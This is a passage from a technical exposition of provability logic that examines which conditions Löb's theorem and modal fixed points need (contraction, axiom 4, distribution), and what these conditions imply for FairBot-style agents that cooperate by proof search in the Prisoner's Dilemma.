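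Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, checks logics of knowledge and belief against a shorter list: the fixed point, distribution, axiom 4 and necessitation. KD45, a standard logic of belief, has the last three, as well as an axiom that the agent's beliefs are consistent, ¬□⊥. If the agent can also form self-referential beliefs, the logic has the fixed point too. Löb's theorem then holds and, together with ¬□⊥, yields ⊥, so the logic is inconsistent. Ahrenbach can leave the propositional steps off the list because these logics are classical. The paper's derivation goes directly from □L→(□□L→□A) and □L→□□L to □L→□A, a step that contains both a permutation and a contraction.

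A failed check blocks this proof, but a different proof of Löb's theorem may still work. Permutation, for example, is unnecessary in a logic that lets us infer (C→D)→(B→D) from B→C. Applied to line 9, this rule gives (□□L→□A)→(□L→□A), and line 10 then follows from line 7 by transitivity. Axiom 4 is not always necessary either. *Cyclic Henkin Logic* (2021) builds on a class of provability predicates that satisfy Löb's rule but not axiom 4, and modalised fixed points are still unique there. Kurahashi also cites a result of Montagna's that replaces axiom 4 with two general statements the theory must prove: that all logical axioms are provable, and that the provable formulas are closed under modus ponens.

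To show that Löb's theorem itself fails, we need a sentence A such that □A→A is a theorem and A is not. Kurahashi gives such examples for predicates that satisfy necessitation, axiom 4 and monotonicity, but not distribution. For some of these predicates, arithmetic proves ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥→⊥, so ⊥ is the counterexample. Monotonicity is therefore too weak to replace distribution in the checklist.

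### Which contraction to check

Logicians use the word "contraction" for several principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the law (B→(B→C))→(B→C) from the rule that allows inferring B→C from B→(B→C), and both from structural contraction, by which whatever follows from two copies of a premise also follows from one. Löb's proof only needs to infer the theorem B→C from the theorem B→(B→C), and only when B has the form □A.

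A logic may also reject contraction for its main conditional but have it for another conditional that it can define. An example is Jan Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, with values 0, ½ and 1. The value of B→C is 1 if B's value is at most C's, and otherwise it is 1 minus the difference. If B has value ½ and C has value 0, then B→C has value ½, so B→(B→C) has value 1 and contraction fails. But B→(B→(B→C)) always has the same value as B→(B→C), so the doubled conditional B→(B→C), written B⇒C, does obey contraction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Moh used this fact in 1954 to derive Curry's paradox in Łukasiewicz's logic.

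The same device rescues Löb's proof. Suppose that we add to this logic a box with necessitation, distribution and axiom 4, and that some L is equivalent to □L⇒A. The steps that led to line 10 now lead to

□L → (□L → (□L → □A)).

Three uses of □L reduce to two, which gives □L⇒□A. With □A→A we get □L⇒A, which is equivalent to L. Necessitation gives □L, and two applications of modus ponens give A. So when a logic fails the contraction check, it is worth checking whether some fixed number of uses of a premise can replace any larger number.

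### Gödel's second theorem with almost no logic

Lev Beklemishev and Daniyar Shamkanov approached contraction from the other direction in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, by asking how little logic Gödel's theorem requires. Their abstract provability structures have no negation, conjunction or conditional. Such a structure consists of a collection of sentences, a relation x ≤ y that means "y follows from x", two fixed sentences ⊤ and ⊥, and two operations. The sentence □x expresses that x is provable, and ⊠x expresses that x is refutable. The relation ≤ is reflexive and transitive, and the operations satisfy four conditions:

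- C1: if x ≤ y, then □x ≤ □y and ⊠y ≤ ⊠x.
- C2: ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥.
- C3: if x ≤ □y and x ≤ ⊠y, then x ≤ ⊠⊤.
- C4: ⊠x ≤ □⊠x.

A sentence x is provable if ⊤ ≤ x and refutable if x ≤ ⊥, and the structure is consistent unless ⊤ ≤ ⊥. ⊠⊤ means that ⊤ is refutable, so it expresses that the structure is inconsistent. C3 then means that if x implies that some sentence is both provable and refutable, x implies inconsistency. C4 is a version of axiom 4 for refutability.

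Beklemishev and Shamkanov need only one fixed point, a sentence p equivalent to ⊠p. It expresses its own refutability, whereas Gödel's sentence expresses its own unprovability. Robert Jeroslow had noticed that a sentence of this sort gives the second incompleteness theorem under weaker conditions. The proof is short:

1. By C4, ⊠p ≤ □⊠p. Since p and ⊠p are equivalent, C1 makes □⊠p equivalent to □p, so ⊠p ≤ □p.
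2. Trivially, ⊠p ≤ ⊠p. C3 applies with ⊠p for x and p for y, and gives ⊠p ≤ ⊠⊤. Therefore p ≤ ⊠⊤.
3. Suppose that the structure refutes ⊠⊤, so ⊠⊤ ≤ ⊥. Then p ≤ ⊥, and C1 gives ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p.
4. By C2, ⊤ ≤ ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠p ≤ p ≤ ⊥, so the structure is inconsistent.

A consistent structure with such a fixed point therefore cannot refute the statement of its own inconsistency. Step 2 and C1 also imply ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤, which expresses the same theorem inside the structure. If x ≤ ⊤ also holds for every x, then p is equivalent to ⊠⊤, so the fixed point is unique. Kumasaka and Kurahashi derive Löb's theorem in a similar setting using conjunctions and a separate fixed point for each sentence.

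Although these structures have no conditional, C3 contains a hidden contraction, because each of its two assumptions derives something from x while its conclusion uses x only once. To make this explicit, Beklemishev and Shamkanov use systems that have a conditional and count how often each premise occurs. In these systems, B→(B→C) is a theorem exactly when C follows from two copies of B. If the system has contraction and its box satisfies Löb's three conditions, then C1 to C4 hold with □¬x for ⊠x, and the proof above works. But the proof applies C3 only with ⊠p in place of x, and ⊠p is now the boxed formula □¬p, so contraction for boxed premises is enough, as in Löb's proof. Uniqueness also requires weakening, again only for boxed premises.

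### A system that fails only the contraction check

To find out whether contraction was necessary, Beklemishev and Shamkanov built a modal system S without it. Its formulas are built from ⊥, the conditional, the box and an operator fp that creates fixed points. If every x in A(x) lies under a box, then fp x.A(x) is a formula, and S proves it equivalent to A(fp x.A(x)). So fp x.□x is a Henkin sentence. S has necessitation, distribution, axiom 4 and weakening, and it meets every condition on the checklist except contraction.

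S works with sequents, which for our purposes have the form Γ ⇒ A. Such a sequent means that A follows from the premises in Γ, using each at most once. To prove B→C from Γ, one adds B to the premises and proves C. To use a premise B→C, one has to prove B, and the premises used in that proof are not available for the rest. To prove □A from boxed premises, one proves A from the same premises after removing the box from some of them and discarding any that are not needed. One cannot use the same copy of a premise both with and without its box.

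The effect shows up at line 11 of Löb's proof. Let A be ⊥, so that L is fp x.¬□x, a Gödel sentence. S derives □⊥ from two copies of □L. It removes the box from one copy and keeps the other, which leaves the premises L and □L. Since L unfolds to □L→⊥, modus ponens yields ⊥. With only one copy of □L, we can either remove the box, which gives us L but no □L to apply it to, or keep the box, in which case we cannot use L. So S proves line 10 but not line 11.

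This argument covers every possible proof because S has no cut rule, which would join a proof of B to a proof that uses B as a premise. Beklemishev and Shamkanov show that S does not need one, because whenever two proofs could be joined this way, their conclusion has a direct proof with fewer steps than the two combined. We can therefore check whether a formula is provable by working backwards from it, and often only one rule could have produced it.

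Take the Henkin sentence h = fp x.□x. The last step in a proof of h would have to derive it from □h by unfolding the definition, and the last step in a proof of □h would have to derive it from h. The search never reaches an axiom, so S does not prove h. But S does prove h→□h and □h→h. The rule that infers A from A→□A and □A→A, which Beklemishev and Shamkanov call the Henkin rule, therefore leads from theorems to a non-theorem. Löb's rule fails too, because it infers A from □A→A alone.

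S also does not prove □(□⊥→⊥)→□⊥, the formal version of the second incompleteness theorem, so Löb's axiom fails even when A is ⊥. But S is not a counterexample to the ordinary form of the theorem, because it cannot prove ¬□⊥. That would require a proof of ⊥ from □⊥, which no rule of S could produce. Beklemishev and Shamkanov expected that they could get a counterexample by adding another fixed point and an operator like the "!" of linear logic, which marks premises that may be reused, but they left this for future work.

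Fixed points in S are not unique. The system has no rule for renaming variables, so fp x.□x and fp y.□y are different formulas, and the search for a derivation of one from the other again loops forever. Each choice of variable gives a new Henkin sentence that is not equivalent to the others, and the same happens with Gödel sentences. A renaming rule would make these variants equivalent, but p ↔ □p would still have the inequivalent solutions h and ⊤, because S proves ⊤ but not h.

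### FairBot without contraction

S was not designed for agents, but we can use it to work out a match between two copies of a FairBot that searches for proofs in S. If the self-reference comes from the fp operator, the sentence "FairBot cooperates" is h. S does not prove h, so neither copy finds the proof it is looking for, and both defect. S does not refute h either, because it cannot derive ⊥ from □h, so the fixed point is independent of S. The equation's other solution is ⊤, which S does prove. If "FairBot cooperates" were ⊤, both copies would cooperate, so FairBot's rule no longer settles the outcome on its own.

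The same FairBot still cooperates with CooperateBot, since S proves ⊤, and still defects against DefectBot. But it no longer cooperates with agents whose own cooperation depends on a proof about FairBot.

Two FairBots with different code do no better. The previous section's argument for them itself uses contraction, since it derives both □a and □b from the single premise □(a∧b), and S would require two copies of that premise. We can avoid that step. From □a→b, necessitation and distribution give □□a→□b. Axiom 4 gives □a→□□a, and the other FairBot's definition gives □b→a, so □a→a follows by transitivity. This derivation doesn't use contraction, and only Löb's theorem is missing to conclude a. But if we build a as fp x.□□x, the search for a proof of a leads through □□a and □a back to a, and S does not prove a.

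### Infinite proofs

The search for a proof of h fails only because proofs in S must be finite. Beklemishev and Shamkanov also describe a system S\*, which has the same rules but allows infinite proofs. In S\* the endless sequence h, □h, h, □h, … counts as a proof of h. More generally, Löb's rule holds in S\*, even though S\* also lacks contraction. Two copies of a FairBot that accepts proofs in S\* would therefore cooperate. Although a computer could not write out an infinite proof, it could recognise one that repeats in a loop, as the proof of h does.

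Shamkanov had already used loops to characterise GL, a result Iemhoff (2021) explains in *Reasoning in circles*. In a circular proof in K4, the normal modal logic with axiom 4, a branch may stop at a formula that is not an axiom, provided the same formula appears elsewhere on that branch. The formulas with such proofs are exactly the theorems of GL.

Löb's axiom is a simple example. We want to derive □A from □(□A→A). K4's rule for the box lets us use a boxed premise both with and without its box, so it is enough to derive A from □A→A and □(□A→A). By modus ponens, it is enough to derive □A from □(□A→A). This is the derivation we set out to find, so the circular proof is complete.

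In S\* this circle does not close, because a single copy of □(□A→A) cannot appear both with and without its box. S\* therefore does not prove Löb's axiom, even when A is ⊥, so it does not have the formal version of the second incompleteness theorem. The usual way of deriving Löb's axiom from Löb's rule breaks down in the same place. Write X for □A→A and B for □X→□A, which is Löb's axiom. With distribution and axiom 4 we can prove

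□B → (□X → (□X → □A)).

Contraction on □X would turn this into □B→B, and Löb's rule would then give B. So a logic can have the rule without the axiom. FairBot's cooperation with its copy needs only the rule.

### Arithmetic without contraction

S and S\* are modal systems whose fixed points come from a special operator, while FairBot reasons in arithmetic. An arithmetic may prove instances of contraction even if its underlying logic lacks it. Beklemishev and Shamkanov recall a similar case in set theory. Vyacheslav Grishin showed that without contraction, one can consistently assume that every condition defines a set. In classical logic, this assumption leads to Russell's paradox. But adding the axiom that sets with the same members are equal makes the theory prove contraction.

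Shamkanov studied a version of Peano arithmetic whose logic has weakening but no general contraction, in work still unpublished in 2016. This arithmetic allows contraction for boxed formulas, so the second incompleteness theorem holds in it. Beklemishev and Shamkanov concluded that logicians still had no convincing example of a mathematical theory in a weak logic for which the theorem fails. Löb's proof also applies contraction only to a boxed formula, □L. If the other items on the checklist hold in Shamkanov's arithmetic, two FairBots that search for proofs in it will cooperate.

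An arithmetic that lacks contraction even for boxed formulas might be too weak to be very useful. Priest notes in Inference that logicians have done little work on arithmetic without contraction, and he suspects that it cannot prove many standard results of number theory.

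## Testing whether fixed points are definable and unique

Löb's proof begins with a fixed-point sentence. A modal logic has the fixed-point property if every modalised equation has a solution expressible as a formula of the logic. Many logics lack this property, and a very small frame is often enough to show it.

### A test with one world

On the frame whose only world is accessible from itself, □A has the same value as A, so we can evaluate any modal formula by deleting its boxes and using ordinary truth tables. Suppose every theorem of a logic holds on this frame, whatever values the propositional letters have. If the logic proved B ↔ ¬□B for some formula B, then B ↔ ¬B would be true on the frame, which is impossible. So Gödel's equation has no solution in the logic, and the fixed-point property fails.

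Modus ponens, necessitation and monotonicity all preserve truth on this frame, so it is enough to check the axioms. Distribution becomes (A→B)→(A→B), which is a tautology. Here are the remaining axioms of KD, of GL and of S4, a logic often used for knowledge:

| Logic | Axioms besides distribution | With the boxes deleted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD | ¬□⊥ | ¬⊥ | no fixed-point property |
| S4 | □A→A and □A→□□A | A→A in both cases | no fixed-point property |
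| GL | □(□A→A)→□A | (A→A)→A, false if A is false | the test does not apply |

Suppose two FairBots use a logic that holds on the frame, and we add their definitions, a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, as axioms. Both definitions are true on the frame whether a and b are both true or both false, so the axioms neither prove nor refute that the agents cooperate. If the agents have nothing else to reason from, they find no proof and defect. An arithmetical theory can prove more about a and b than their definitions, so it may still settle the question, as it does for some Rosser predicates.

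This is so even in the logic K, which has only distribution and necessitation. K does obey a weak form of Löb's rule, in that it proves A whenever it proves □A→A. If K does not prove A, then A fails somewhere on a finite tree. Take a world where A fails that is as far from the root as possible. A is true at every world accessible from it, so □A→A is false there, and K does not prove □A→A. But once we add p ↔ □p as an axiom, □p→p is a theorem and p is not, because p can be false on the reflexive one-world frame. FairBot needs a version of Löb's rule that still holds after we add the agents' definitions.

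Some logics that cannot define a Gödel sentence stay consistent when we add one, while others become inconsistent. Suppose we add a new sentence g and the axiom g ↔ ¬□g. KD stays consistent, since its axioms and the new one all hold in a model with two worlds, each accessible only from the other, where g is true at one and false at the other. S4 becomes inconsistent, because □g implies g, which implies ¬□g, so S4 proves ¬□g. It therefore proves g, and by necessitation □g. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) gives a similar result for HC, a system with separate variables for problems and for propositions. HC proves □⊥→⊥, and adding a sentence P equivalent to □P→⊥ lets us derive ⊥ using Löb's theorem.

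The test can only give a negative answer, and some logics that escape it still lack fixed points. Add to K4 the axiom □⊥ ∨ ◇□⊥, where ◇ is short for ¬□¬. It means that every world either is an end world or has access to one. With the boxes deleted the axiom is false, so the test does not apply. But the axiom holds on a frame with an end world v and a world w that has access to itself and to v. On this frame the equation

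p ↔ □(p → □⊥)

has no solution. The right-hand side is true at v, so p is true there. At w, □⊥ is false, so p→□⊥ is true at w exactly when p is false at w. It is true at v in any case. So p would have to be true at w exactly when it is false at w.

### Löb's axiom and fixed points over K4

Any logic that extends K4 without Löb's axiom must fail on some equation. Litak and Visser (2019), in *Lewisian Fixed Points I*, describe GL as the smallest extension of K4 in which modalised formulas have definable fixed points. To see why, suppose that an extension of K4 has a fixed point F for the formula □p→A, so that F ↔ (□F→A) is a theorem. Then:

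1. The extension proves □F→□A, as in the first eleven lines of Löb's proof.
2. By necessitation it proves □(□F→□A), so □(□A→A) implies □(□F→A).
3. Since □F→A is equivalent to F, □(□A→A) implies □F.
4. With step 1, □(□A→A) implies □A, which is Löb's axiom.

Uniqueness is just as closely tied to Löb's axiom. Let r and q be two solutions of an equation p ↔ A(p) in which p is modalised. If r and q agree at all accessible worlds, then A(r) and A(q) have the same value at the current world, because A depends on p only under boxes. This step needs K4, since A(p) may contain nested boxes. So □(r↔q)→(r↔q) is a theorem, and Löb's rule gives r↔q.

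For the converse, we can borrow an equation from Visser and Litak (2024), in *Lewis and Brouwer Meet Strong Löb*. They work in intuitionistic logic and with the stronger principle (□A→A)→A, which in classical logic would make □⊥ a theorem. Their equation is p ↔ (A ∨ □p), where p does not occur in A. It always has the solution ⊤, and A is also a solution wherever □A→A holds. Suppose that an extension of K4 proves that two formulas agree at a world if they satisfy the same modalised equation at that world and at all worlds accessible from it. Applied to A and ⊤, this gives

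(□A→A) ∧ □(□A→A) → A.

If we put a box in front of both sides, axiom 4 reduces the left-hand side to □(□A→A), which gives Löb's axiom again. Over K4, therefore, Löb's axiom, the definability of fixed points and their provable uniqueness are equivalent.

In GL, equations of the form p ↔ □A(p) are the easiest to solve. Replacing p with ⊤ on the right gives the solution, □A(⊤). If □A(p) is true at a world, then by axiom 4 it is also true at every accessible world, so p is true at every world used to evaluate the formula. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) shows that the same substitution works in three logics with two different boxes. One would use logics of this kind to model two agents that search for proofs in different theories.

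### Fixed points without axiom 4

Lorenzo Sacchetti found logics that lack axiom 4 and still have the fixed-point property. For each n of at least 2, Sacchetti's logic consists of K and the axiom

□(□ⁿA→A) → □A.

If the inner box is replaced with □ⁿ, de Jongh's derivation of axiom 4 in GL yields only □A→□ⁿ⁺¹A. For n = 2, whatever holds at all worlds one step away also holds at all worlds three steps away, but may fail at a world two steps away. In a simple frame for this logic, the worlds are the natural numbers, and a smaller number is accessible from a larger one when their difference is odd. World 1 is accessible from 2, and 0 from 1, but 0 is not accessible from 2.

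Sacchetti's proof did not provide a way to calculate the fixed points, and Sacchetti asked whether a constructive proof exists. Kurahashi and Okawa (2018), in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability*, found one. Their method depends on the number of boxes above each occurrence of p, which they call its depth. If □A(p) is true at a world, it is also true at the worlds n steps away, 2n steps away and so on. So it is safe to replace p with ⊤ only at depths divisible by n. For n = 2 and an equation p ↔ □A(p), the procedure is this:

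1. Replace p with ⊤ wherever its depth is even.
2. The remaining occurrences have odd depth. Replace each of them with the whole formula from step 1, which puts every p at an even depth.
3. Replace p with ⊤ again.

Take p ↔ □¬p, where p has depth 1. Step 1 changes nothing, step 2 gives □¬□¬p, and step 3 gives □¬□¬⊤, which is equivalent to □¬□⊥. In GL the solution would be □⊥. Negating the new solution solves Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, so the Gödel sentence of this logic is ¬□¬□⊥. It expresses that the consistency of the theory is unprovable, whereas in GL the Gödel sentence is equivalent to consistency itself. The two solutions come apart at rank 2:

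| World | Accessible worlds | ¬□⊥ (GL's solution) | ¬□¬□⊥ (solution for n = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | false |
| 1 | 0 | true | true |
| 2 | 1 | true | false |
| 3 | 0 and 2 | true | true |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | true | false |

For larger n the procedure takes more rounds, and each round removes one possible remainder of the depth after division by n. The solutions get long and may not be the simplest possible. For example, for p ↔ □□¬p with n = 3, a general theorem by Kurahashi and Okawa gives a solution with three nested copies of the right-hand side, but they show that two are enough.

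The solution in the last column alternates forever, so we can't read an agent's actual move off the high ranks as we can in GL, where all values have settled by then. Instead we have to determine which of the boxed sentences are really provable, and for that we need to know whether Löb's rule holds.

Löb's rule holds here, although Löb's axiom does not. At world 2, □(□⊥→⊥) is true and □⊥ is false, so the axiom fails even when A is ⊥. To derive the rule, we assume that □A→A is a theorem. Monotonicity gives □□A→□A, and repeating this gives □ⁿA→A. By necessitation, □(□ⁿA→A) is a theorem, so Sacchetti's axiom gives □A, and A follows from □A→A. Unlike the argument for K, this derivation still works when we add the agents' definitions. It also settles the truth value of the Gödel sentence, because a consistent theory with such a box cannot prove ¬□⊥, so □¬□⊥ is false and ¬□¬□⊥ is true.

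For two FairBots with moves a and b, let c be a∧b. By their definitions, c is equivalent to □a ∧ □b. Boxes combine over conjunction in these logics, so c ↔ □(a∧b), which is c ↔ □c. By Löb's rule c is a theorem, so both agents cooperate. We need the step from □a ∧ □b to □(a∧b) to show that c is a Henkin sentence, and this step can fail in a non-normal logic. To prove c by Löb's rule, we need only the reverse step, which follows from monotonicity.

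Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*, shows that much weaker substitutes for axiom 4 also preserve Löb's rule. If a provability predicate satisfies distribution, then □ⁿA→□ⁿ⁺ᵏA for some n, k ≥ 1 is enough. The proof adjusts Löb's sentence. For example, if we have only □A→□□□A, we take a sentence L equivalent to (□L ∧ □□L) → A. From □L and □□L we get □□□L, and distribution lets us combine these into □(L ∧ □L ∧ □□L). The formula inside the box implies A, so we get □A. If □A→A is a theorem, we also get A. This proves L, hence □L and □□L, and hence A.

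For each of Sacchetti's logics, Kurahashi constructed a provability predicate of Peano arithmetic whose modal laws are exactly those of the logic. These predicates have the form "there is a number such that for all numbers …", so a program cannot confirm that one holds simply by finding a proof. They therefore suit agents defined as arithmetical formulas better than agents that run on a computer.

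### Predicate logic

The alternating pattern also explains why GL loses the fixed-point property when we add quantifiers. Franco Montagna showed that ∀u∃v□(p→P(u,v)) has no fixed point in predicate GL, and Craig Smoryński simplified the example to ∀u□(p→P(u)). *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics* (Iwata and Kurahashi, 2019) describes Smoryński's model. Its worlds are the natural numbers, and the worlds accessible from n are the numbers smaller than n. The objects at world n are the numbers from n upwards, and P(m) is true at n unless m is n+1.

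Only world n−1 can make the formula false at world n, because P(u) fails at a lower world k only for the object k+1, and the only such object that exists at n is n itself. So p is false at n exactly when it is true at n−1, which means p is true at even n and false at odd n. But Smoryński proved that a sentence with no predicate symbol except P is true either at finitely many worlds of this model or at all but finitely many, so no such sentence can be the fixed point.

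The substitution principle behind the uniqueness proof still holds in predicate GL, so any fixed points that exist are unique. Iwata and Kurahashi also show that fixed points are again definable if we replace Löb's axiom with □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ for a fixed n, which limits the length of paths through accessible worlds. We can then find the fixed point by substituting A into itself n+1 times and replacing p with ⊤, because each substitution settles the value of p at one more rank. But Peano arithmetic does not prove □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ for any n, so the resulting logic is not a logic of its ordinary provability predicate.

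### Fixed points without negation or a conditional

Kumasaka and Kurahashi study existence and uniqueness in the abstract provability structures of the previous section, which have an order, an operation □ for provability and an operation ⊠ for refutability. They call the number of ⊠'s in an expression its degree. The algebraic version of the one-world test is the two-element structure in which □ changes nothing and ⊠ swaps ⊤ and ⊥. In this structure, an expression of even degree, such as ⊠□⊠x, leaves both elements unchanged and so has two fixed points, while an expression of odd degree swaps them and has none.

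Their results concern structures in which x ≤ ⊤ for every x. Every expression of degree two has a fixed point in all such structures; for ⊠⊠x, it is ⊠⊤. For degree four they can prove this only in some cases, and they conjecture that it is not true in general. Fixed points of odd degree need an extra assumption, and the possible assumptions form a hierarchy. Consider the equations

p = ⊠p, p = ⊠□p, p = ⊠□□p, …

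If one of these equations has a solution in a structure, all the later ones do too, and the solution is always ⊠⊤. If the first equation has a solution, every expression with at least one ⊠ has exactly one fixed point.

The converse fails at every step of the hierarchy. To separate the first two equations, Kumasaka and Kurahashi use a structure with five elements. Besides ⊤ and ⊥ it contains b₀, b₁ and c, with b₁ and c both above b₀. The two operations have these values:

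| x | ⊤ | b₁ | c | b₀ | ⊥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □x | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ | b₁ | ⊥ |
| ⊠x | b₀ | b₀ | b₀ | c | ⊤ |

The operator ⊠ maps no element to itself, so p = ⊠p has no solution. But □b₀ = b₁ and ⊠b₁ = b₀, so b₀ solves p = ⊠□p.

The picture becomes simpler when the structure also has conjunctions and satisfies

□y ∧ ⊠(y∧z) ≤ ⊠z,

which means that if y is provable and y∧z is refutable, then z is refutable. This condition plays the role of distribution. Under it, every expression of even degree built from □ and ⊠ has a fixed point, and an expression of odd degree has one exactly when p = ⊠p does.

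For Löb's theorem, a single fixed point is not enough. Kumasaka and Kurahashi assume that for every x there is a p with p = ⊠(p∧x). They derive the theorem in the form "if ⊠x ∧ x ≤ ⊥, then x ≤ ⊥". This is the usual form if x is ¬A and ⊠x is □¬x. The derivation is short:

1. What is refutable is provably refutable, so p ≤ □p. With p = ⊠(p∧x), the distribution condition gives p ≤ ⊠x.
2. Hence p∧x ≤ ⊠x ∧ x ≤ ⊥.
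3. Since p∧x ≤ ⊥, we have ⊠⊥ ≤ ⊠(p∧x) = p. But ⊠⊥ is ⊤, so p is ⊤.
4. Therefore x = p∧x ≤ ⊥.

Löb's theorem does not restore the fixed points, even together with the distribution condition. Kumasaka and Kurahashi's structure without a Gödel sentence satisfies both and has no fixed points of odd degree. Three elements ⊥ < q < ⊤ are enough for an example. Let □ change nothing, let ⊠ swap q and ⊤, and let ⊠⊥ be ⊤. No element equals its own refutability. Löb's theorem holds because ⊠x ∧ x is q when x is q or ⊤, so it lies below ⊥ only when x is ⊥. But ⊠⊠⊤ is ⊤ and ⊠⊤ is q, so ⊠⊠⊤ ≤ ⊠⊤ fails, and so does the second incompleteness theorem as expressed inside the structure. Löb's theorem holds here only as a rule, which is too weak to produce fixed points, as it was in K.

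### Löb-safe logics

To avoid the inconsistency that Löb's theorem causes in KD45 for agents with self-referential beliefs, Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics, in which the theorem fails. Both have an operator K for what an agent knows and an operator B for what it believes, and both operators satisfy distribution. The remaining axioms are these:

| Axiom | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | K(A) → A | both |
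| Belief consistency | B(A) → ¬B(¬A) | both |
| Knowledge entails belief | K(A) → B(A) | both |
| Reasonable belief | B(A) → ¬B(¬K(A)) | first |
| Supported belief | B(A) → ¬K(¬K(A)) | second |

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation for K. Neither operator has axiom 4. Ahrenbach also rejects the stronger axiom B(A)→B(K(A)), which says that an agent who believes A also believes that it knows A, because it would bring back axiom 4 for belief.

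Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that use these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. We can answer this for FairBot with the one-world test. If we delete K and B, every axiom becomes a tautology, so all theorems of both logics hold on the one-world frame. Suppose two FairBots each cooperate exactly when they believe the other does, so that a ↔ B(b) and b ↔ B(a). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these definitions on that frame, so the logics cannot prove either. Agents that believe only what they can derive will therefore defect. Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates exactly when B(⊥) holds. Both logics refute B(⊥), so they prove that FairBot defects, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about the ordinary FairBot.

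The test also shows that neither logic has a formula equivalent to the statement that the agent does not believe it. Ahrenbach wants agents to be able to reason about such sentences, so suppose we add a sentence s with the axiom s ↔ ¬B(s). In the first logic:

1. K(s) implies s, and hence ¬B(s). It also implies B(s). So the logic proves ¬K(s).
2. By necessitation it proves K(¬K(s)), and hence B(¬K(s)).
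3. By reasonable belief, B(s) would imply ¬B(¬K(s)), so the logic proves ¬B(s).
4. It therefore proves s, and by necessitation K(s), which contradicts step 1.

In the second logic, K(¬K(s)) from step 2 contradicts supported belief in the same way. So both logics are inconsistent for agents that accept this sentence, even though the derivation uses neither axiom 4 nor Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach's definition of safety requires only that one of the conditions for Löb's proof fail, which is not enough to rule out other paradoxes.

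Such a sentence can come up when an agent plays against a copy of itself. If the agent cooperates exactly when it does not believe that its opponent will cooperate, then s is the statement that it cooperates. In GL the corresponding equation is p ↔ ¬□p, whose solution ¬□⊥ is true, so the agent cooperates with its copy. But if a FairBot used one of the Löb-safe logics and took this agent's definition as an axiom, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and DefectBot would exploit it. The axioms about knowledge cause this inconsistency. Without them, the belief operator would obey only the laws of KD, which are consistent with the definition of s.

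## Non-normal logics: when provability is not closed under modus ponens

Ahrenbach's logics avoid Löb's theorem by dropping axiom 4. The other obvious option is to drop distribution, □(A→B)→(□A→□B), which gives a non-normal logic. Every provability predicate is still true of exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA), which are closed under modus ponens, but PA may be unable to prove that the predicate is closed under modus ponens. This affects agents that cooperate by proof, because they depend on what PA can prove about their own proof searches.

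### Four conditions on a provability predicate

Distribution combines two weaker principles. Logicians who study non-normal provability logics therefore work with four conditions:

- **E**: if PA proves A↔B, it proves □A↔□B.
- **M** (monotonicity): if PA proves A→B, it proves □A→□B.
- **C**: PA proves □A∧□B → □(A∧B).
- **D3**: PA proves □A→□□A, which is axiom 4.

M implies E. M and C together amount to distribution: from □(A→B) and □A, C gives □((A→B)∧A), and M then gives □B.

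The weakest logic here is N, which adds only necessitation to classical propositional logic. EN is N with rule E, MN is N with rule M, and ECN is EN with axiom C. Adding C to MN gives the normal logic K. Other letters stand for additional principles: 4 for axiom 4, P for ¬□⊥, D for ¬(□A∧□¬A), and R for the rule that infers ¬□A from ¬A. P, D and R are equivalent in a normal logic but have different strengths in N.

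Even E fails for a predicate defined by Andrzej Mostowski, which holds of A when some number codes a proof of A that is not also a proof of 0≠0. If every proof has only one conclusion, this excludes just the sentence 0≠0, so PA trivially refutes □(0≠0). But 0≠0 is equivalent to 0≠0 ∧ 0≠0, and PA cannot refute □(0≠0 ∧ 0≠0) without proving its own consistency in the ordinary sense. C and D3 both hold, because neither a conjunction nor a sentence of the form □A is ever the sentence 0≠0.

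E lets an agent ignore how its opponent is written. A FairBot that uses Mostowski's predicate defects against DefectBot, but PA can prove this only if DefectBot's formula is literally 0≠0. So without E, a modal agent does not always provably make the same move against opponents that provably play alike.

### Two worlds without distribution

Distribution holds on every Kripke frame, so logics without it need different models. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (Kogure 2025) uses models in which each world has a collection of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods. □A is true at a world if the set of worlds where A is true is one of its neighbourhoods. The set of all worlds must be a neighbourhood of every world, which gives necessitation. E holds automatically, because equivalent formulas are true at the same worlds. C holds if the intersection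 of two neighbourhoods of a world is always a neighbourhood of that world, and M holds if every set that includes a neighbourhood of a world is one too.

Two worlds, u and v, are enough to show how distribution can fail. In the first frame below, each world's neighbourhoods are all the non-empty sets of worlds. In the second, each world's neighbourhoods are the empty set and {u, v}.

| A is true at | □A in the first frame | □A in the second frame |
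|---|---|---|
| neither world | false at both | true at both |
| u only | true at both | false at both |
| v only | true at both | false at both |
| both worlds | true at both | true at both |

Let p be true only at u. In the first frame, □p and □(p→⊥) are true but □⊥ is false. This frame satisfies M and axiom 4 but not C. In the second frame, □⊥ and □(⊥→p) are true but □p is false. This one satisfies C and axiom 4 but not M.

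The two frames also have different fixed points. In the first frame, Henkin's equation p ↔ □p has the solutions ⊤ and ⊥, while Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p has none. In the second frame, each equation has exactly one solution, ⊤ for Henkin's and ⊥ for Gödel's. Löb's rule fails in both frames. In the second frame, for example, if p is true only at u, then □p is false everywhere, so □p→p is true everywhere but p is not.

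Neighbourhood semantics does not work for N because N lacks E. Melvin Fitting, Wiktor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński, who introduced N, gave it Kripke-like models with a separate accessibility relation for each formula. The truth of □B depends on the worlds accessible by B's own relation, so equivalent formulas can behave differently under the box.

### Which logic belongs to which predicates

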